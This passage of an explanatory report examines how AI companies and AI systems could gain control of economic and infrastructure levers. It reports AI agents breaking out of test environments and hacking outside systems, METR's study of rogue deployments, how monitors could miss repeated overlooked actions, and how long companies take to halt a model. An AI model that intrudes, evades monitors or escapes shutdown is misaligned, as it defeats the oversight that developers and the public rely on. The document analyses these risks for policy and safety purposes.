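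AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues that a company shouldn't become part of military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations, because voters can't remove its executives. This is a good argument when the law already covers the operation. Amodei argued that surveillance law was written before AI could read everyone's messages, so the law might permit a great deal. Anthropic's terms had limited what a few officials could do with Claude and had also given a few executives a say over the military, and the department removed both the limit and the executives' say when it replaced Claude.

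### Laws, auditors and angry neighbours

Governments can limit AI companies in ways other than buying from other suppliers. Some of these limits are already in force, but the American bills are only proposals.

| Limit | Who decides | What it can do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | The US Commerce Department | Stop a company from equipping data centres in some countries | In force |
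| White House accord | The companies, under pressure from the president | Bring in outside auditors | Voluntary, with deadlines from 31 December |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Inspect models, fine companies, restrict sales | In force |
| Three proposals in Congress | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Block dangerous models | None has passed |
| Local votes | Residents | Restrict new data centres | Passed in dozens of places |

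AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January. Good auditors might discover a plan to give a model secret loyalties. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the deadlines are not legally binding.

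The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A company with sales of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion, though losing its European customers would probably hurt it more. The Commission may open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI this month, after their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts such research.

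Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three US proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act. All three would let a new regulator block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but an executive who wanted power could use a model inside the company without releasing it. The SAFE AI draft addresses this more directly by placing government evaluators inside the companies. All three would also put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which already decides who abroad may buy advanced chips. A faction that captured the department could then both block models and control chip exports.

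Local opposition is harder to capture, because a company can lobby one department in Washington far more easily than forty towns. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). These votes don't affect data centres already running, however, and a company can look for another town.

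### Could the companies outgrow all this?

*Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could make a few companies too rich and capable for existing institutions to restrain. No company currently earns as much as 1% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion a year. Annual sales of $50 billion equal about 0.04% of that. If those sales tripled every year, they would pass 1% in three years, and if they doubled, in five. Sales overstate a company's share of output because they include what it pays its suppliers. Growth like that rarely lasts, but few earlier companies sold something that might replace most kinds of human work.

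Wealth on that scale could change governments' incentives. Today a government needs healthy, educated citizens partly because they work and pay taxes. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, officials would have less reason to listen to anybody else. If AI could do the work, large projects would also need fewer willing people, as Forethought argues would happen with coups. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million.

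80,000 Hours illustrates the argument with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems learn to do AI research in 2029. The US government puts all AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block an Apex merger, the council's economic models predict a collapse, and the proposal fails. Apex gains this influence by supplying the advice its regulators rely on, without breaking into anything or threatening anyone.

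The story depends on Apex staying ahead, and 80,000 Hours gives several reasons why a real company might not. AI that improves AI could run into limits early, which would let rivals catch up. If developers rely less on expensive training, many more companies could afford to build leading models. Competition could also give everyone, including voters, journalists and regulators, access to very capable AI.

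People who expect states to keep final authority over AI companies can point to what happened to Anthropic. Trump and Hegseth seriously damaged the company with two social media posts, without using the Defense Production Act or seizing a data centre. They could take both steps against a company that was harder to replace. That company would still need electricity from a grid it didn't control and repairs and replacements for its chips, and police could arrest its executives.

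But a government that seized an AI company would still need the company's engineers, or AI systems the company had trained, to run it, and would have to trust whichever it used. The British army had a similar problem in 1974, when it could enter Northern Ireland's power stations but couldn't operate them without their staff. In the story about Apex, the state takes formal control of AI, but the executives keep most of the real power.

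A company's lead over its competitors matters more than its size. The Pentagon could replace Claude in seven months because other companies offered models that were good enough. If the next-best model had been years behind, Hegseth could still have ordered the switch, but it would have left the military with much weaker AI.

The government has already treated Anthropic more gently where the company had something unusual to offer. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would make a new model, Mythos, available for defending computer systems against attack. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on it. News reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos around the same time. The department was still defending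 its supply chain label in court.

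## Which levers could an AI system capture without its operators?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over which people could give Claude orders. An AI system could also gain control of a lever without anyone intending it. This could happen through intrusion, where the system gets into computers nobody gave it access to, or through delegation, where people hand it the work of running something and later find they can't take it back. An intruding system has to keep its access after people notice, while one that people put in charge already has their permission.

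### How long a task can an AI agent finish?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. For most tasks, it sets the length by paying skilled people to attempt the task and timing them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that would take a skilled newcomer two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean it can work alone for two hours.

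The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that also applies to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

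METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which are the skills an intruder would need. Models do worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Keeping control of a lever probably takes a lot of judgement too, because the holder has to guess what the people who want it back will try next.

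### Intrusions that took months to notice

Some AI agents have already entered systems without permission. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models did so in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also entered outside systems, and *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses a case involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate British government test, a Claude model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

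Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, but it didn't discover one from January 2026 until August because its first search had missed the relevant records. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. An intrusion can therefore go unnoticed for seven months even when the intruder isn't hiding. However, nobody depended on what those agents were doing, whereas people would notice within minutes if an agent blocked a country's payments.

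METR has studied whether AI agents could run without their developers' knowledge or permission, which it calls a rogue deployment. According to a summary in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), METR concluded that agents in use in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but couldn't have made it very robust. So they might have captured some computing power but probably couldn't have kept it.

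In artificial scenarios, the monitors that METR examined caught more than 80% of misbehaviour. If a plan needed three forbidden actions and monitors had an independent 80% chance of catching each one, the plan would go undetected less than 1% of the time. The chances aren't independent, though, since a model that found one kind of action the monitors overlook could repeat it.

### What would an intruder still have after a week?

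In February 2016 hackers used the Bangladesh central bank's access to SWIFT to order 35 transfers, worth $951 million, from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed blocked 30 of them, but five went through. Banks recovered $20 million sent to Sri Lanka, but $81 million reached the Philippines, where most of it disappeared through casinos. American prosecutors later blamed North Korea.

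The hackers kept a lot of money, but they gained no control over anyone else's payments, and they lost their access as soon as the bank understood what had happened. An AI intruder would face the same limits. How much it could keep would depend on the type of payment. Banks can reverse a card payment weeks later. A Fedwire payment is final once the Fed credits the receiving bank, so the sender has to ask for the money back. Nobody can reverse a bitcoin payment. Even with these limits, an AI system could use stolen money to rent computers or hire people.

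Levers that depend on legal authority are even harder to capture this way. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. American shares lost about $136 billion and recovered within minutes, once the agency and the White House denied the report. A forged interest rate decision would probably be corrected about as quickly, because the Federal Reserve's staff would go on paying the old rate and its chair could deny the decision on television.

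If staff lose remote control of an electricity grid, they can go to the substations and operate them by hand, as they did in Ukraine in 2015. This doesn't protect against physical damage, and a large transformer can take two years or more to replace. An intruder that wrecked equipment could therefore cause a very long blackout, but it couldn't turn the electricity back on, so it would have nothing to offer in return for obedience.

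Physical custody protects the chip supply. Someone who broke into ASML's computers could steal designs but couldn't move a machine out of the factory. The proposed digital licences for chips would be easier to capture, because a thief could use a stolen signing key without going near a chip.

An intruder could probably keep control of a social media feed the longest, because users rarely notice small changes to how it ranks posts. But engineers constantly adjust the ranking and might undo the intruder's change by accident.

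### How fast can a company stop its own model?

OpenAI has built a central system to track and stop the models running on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system goes down, so disabling the system wouldn't keep a model running. The company also now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

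The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to act. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that under OpenAI's rules, a flagged process stops if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the security alert is a false alarm. So a halt could come half an hour after the alert, and an agent that works several times faster than a person can do a lot in that time. Control Room also can't stop a copy running on someone else's computers. Anthropic had no way to shut down the models it delivered to the Pentagon, and no developer can recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

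In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, to be low for its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review for METR was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal version of the report.

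Intrusion seems unlikely to give an AI system a lasting hold on any major lever today, but most of the reasons are limits on what current models can do. Those limits are a poor long-term safeguard when time horizons grow tenfold in a year. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating research.

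### What people have already handed over

Software ran much of this machinery long before chatbots existed.

| Work | What software does | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Scores each payment for fraud in milliseconds and usually approves or declines it | The customer's bank, or the card network |
| Shopping by AI agents | Finds a product and pays, within limits | The cardholder, who sets the limits or confirms the purchase |
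| Grid balancing | Adjusts power stations every few seconds and recalculates the cheapest mix every few minutes | Control room engineers |
| Grid forecasting | Predicts demand, wind and sunshine, increasingly with machine learning | Engineers, who can keep more power stations in reserve |
| Internet traffic | Finds a new route when a link fails | Network engineers, if their own tools still work |

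Little of this is the kind of AI that METR tests. Payment companies have used machine learning against fraud since the 1990s, while grid balancing mostly uses ordinary equations. General-purpose models came later and started with less authority. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced ways for AI agents to pay with their cards. That summer, California's grid operator planned to test generative AI for reading reports of planned outages, a clerical job that left decisions to its engineers. Telecom companies have been more ambitious. Their industry association grades networks from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous), and China Mobile aimed to reach level 4 by 2025.

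From 2016, an AI system recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and staff decided whether to use them. In 2018 Google let the system change the settings itself, every five minutes. Staff could end AI control at any time and return the cooling to ordinary rules, a fallback that many later systems may lack.

The right to override a system is also less useful when using it depends on that system. In October 2021 a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres from the internet. The company's engineers also lost their remote tools, so they had to go to the buildings, where strict security slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours.

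### Why people might not take it back

*Takeover Not Required* argues that AI won't need to seize important systems, because people will willingly hand over control and will miss whatever chance they have to take it back. The essay belongs to a series run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Writers in the series speak only for themselves.

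In one argument, two investment firms use equally good AI to trade shares. One employs a team to understand each recommendation before acting on it, and the other follows its AI blindly. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the second firm makes far more money because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. Careful firms therefore lose business to careless ones. The most capable system also gets the most work, so any system powerful enough to threaten everyone will probably already be running much of the economy.

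People then treat each improvement as the new minimum. If a hospital saves 100 lives a week without AI and 200 with it, removing the AI means letting 100 more patients die every week. Some respectable experts will always think one more step is safe. The MIRI essay argues that people resist even small shutdowns, citing a 1931 plan to cut off American electricity for two minutes in honour of Thomas Edison, who had just died. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and President Herbert Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights.

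The Edison story is weak evidence, because a tribute gave people little reason to accept a blackout. In March 2019, governments around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within three days of its second fatal crash, although airlines depended on it. A year later, many of them closed schools and much of the economy to slow the spread of COVID-19. But both decisions followed visible deaths, and airlines had other aircraft to fly. People would find it harder to agree to shut down an AI system that had not yet harmed anyone and had no ready replacement.

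*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI system wants power. It argues that people keep economies and governments roughly in line with human wishes by making explicit choices, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and by doing the work, since a system that neglects them too badly stops functioning. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. If AI did most of the work, most of that income would by default no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people need.

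People who expect AI to take over a job stop training for it, and employers stop paying for the training, even before the AI is ready. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment, and it makes the human alternative disappear early. Rebuilding a skilled workforce can be slow. The American government needed eleven years to replace its air traffic controllers after 1981, even with supervisors who knew the job.

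People could also lose a lever without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues point out that disruption alone can stop people from achieving their goals. The Amazon outage of October 2025 was a small example, since neither of the programs that caused it controlled anything afterwards. If many systems ran a power grid or a payment network together, engineers might be unable to change its overall behaviour even though they could switch off any one system.

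### Why institutions might keep control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing case in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products, which is slower, and from changing how organisations work, which is slower still. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, partly because owners had to redesign whole buildings around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can kill people, because regulators and managers there demand evidence first.

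They also doubt that careless companies usually win. In self-driving cars, Uber gave up its programme after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. Cruise lost its California permit over a serious accident, and General Motors then stopped funding it. Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded. They also think people can control a system without approving every action, by limiting what it has access to, auditing it, and installing automatic cut-offs.

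Liability for damage is an important part of this argument. Suppose an AI system would save a utility $20 million a year but might cause a blackout that costs the public $5 billion. If the utility had to pay for the whole blackout, it should refuse any system that raised the yearly chance of one by more than 0.4 percentage points. If the law capped its liability at $100 million, it could profitably accept an increase of up to 20 percentage points. Many American utilities' terms of service limit what they owe customers after an outage, so liability may restrain utilities less than Narayanan and Kapoor hope.

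In a July 2025 reply published by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very fast AI progress, the writer Scott Alexander argued that AI was spreading unusually fast because doctors, lawyers and officials were using chatbots at work without waiting for their institutions' approval. That seems right about individuals, but a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion hasn't given it control of the hospital. In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project published a joint essay on their points of agreement, including that AI systems shouldn't control critical systems. Both sides' support for this rule is encouraging, but it doesn't make utilities or banks follow it.

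Several results from November 2026 fit the slow view. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks AI can finish 80% of the time with what companies saw in their own work. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. At METR's rate of doubling, a 33-fold gap is only about a year and a half of progress. But Naam also found that from June to October, the length of tasks AI could finish in OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly than benchmark trends implied, so the delay could be considerably longer.

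### What would it cost to go back?

People can hand over work without becoming powerless. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the job, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Whether they keep these depends heavily on how hard it is to take the work back, which varies a lot between levers.

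Visa processed about 234 billion payments in its 2024 financial year, or about 640 million a day. If a person spent 30 seconds checking each one, Visa would need around 670,000 people working eight hours every day of the year, so nobody can go back to checking card payments by hand. But banks could go back to older software with simple rules, such as declining large purchases abroad. They would suffer more fraud and annoy more customers, but most payments would still go through. The realistic alternative to advanced AI is often simpler software rather than people, which makes the problem in the MIRI essay easier to solve as long as someone maintains the old programs.

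Levers also differ in how much competition their operators face. Card issuers compete, so the story of the two trading firms fits them fairly well. A grid operator has no rival that can take its customers by being less careful, and neither does the Federal Reserve or ICANN. They can keep engineers practising for software failures without falling behind a rival. The US Naval Academy dropped lessons in navigating by the stars in the 1990s but brought them back in 2015, partly because officers worried about attacks on satellite navigation.

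After the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, officials removed Claude, a deeply embedded AI system, in a little over seven months. This suggests that institutions can still reject an AI system they already use. But they replaced Claude with other companies' models rather than with human analysts. Switching between suppliers prevents any one AI system from becoming indispensable, but dependence on AI in general continues to grow.

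### Who would mend the power lines?

An AI system that ran a power grid would still need people to repair the grid. The United States has more than 100,000 workers who install and repair power lines, and they could refuse to work for a machine, as the power workers in Belfast refused to work for the Executive. Chips also wear out, so an AI system without a supply of replacements would slowly lose computing power.

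This protection is weaker than it looks because people can work for an AI system without knowing it. A repair crew gets a work order and a payment, and a system that had taken over a utility's office work could send both. The crew could refuse only if someone noticed that no person was in charge any more and enough of its members then agreed to stop.

Software can also delay the need for repairs. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 accelerators in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, but staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Someone still had to replace the broken parts eventually. If robots could replace parts and build chip factories and more robots, an AI system could do without human cooperation. Robots can't yet do all of this, so workers who know what is happening could still end an AI system's control within months or years.

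### One model in many control rooms

Suppose 40 large batteries each supply 50 megawatts to the 30-gigawatt grid described earlier, and each has its own control software. If one program wrongly shuts its battery down, the grid's frequency starts to fall by about 0.01 hertz per second, which other equipment can easily correct. If all 40 instead use the same AI model and it wrongly shuts them all down at once, the grid loses 2 gigawatts and its frequency starts to fall by about 0.4 hertz per second. The frequency could then leave the permitted range in little more than a second.

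Shared software has already caused failures like this. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at hospitals and airlines. These were fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to restart many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

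A shared model would also make deliberate capture easier, because a model with unintended goals would have them in every control room that used it. Using different products wouldn't help if they ran on the same model, and three companies already receive most of what businesses spend on language models. A regulator could require neighbouring grid operators or competing banks to use different models, but that would offer little protection if all the models had learned the same mistake from similar training data. Simple software with fixed limits, such as the software in a relay that disconnects a power line when the current is too high, is a safer backup because it doesn't depend on any model's judgement.
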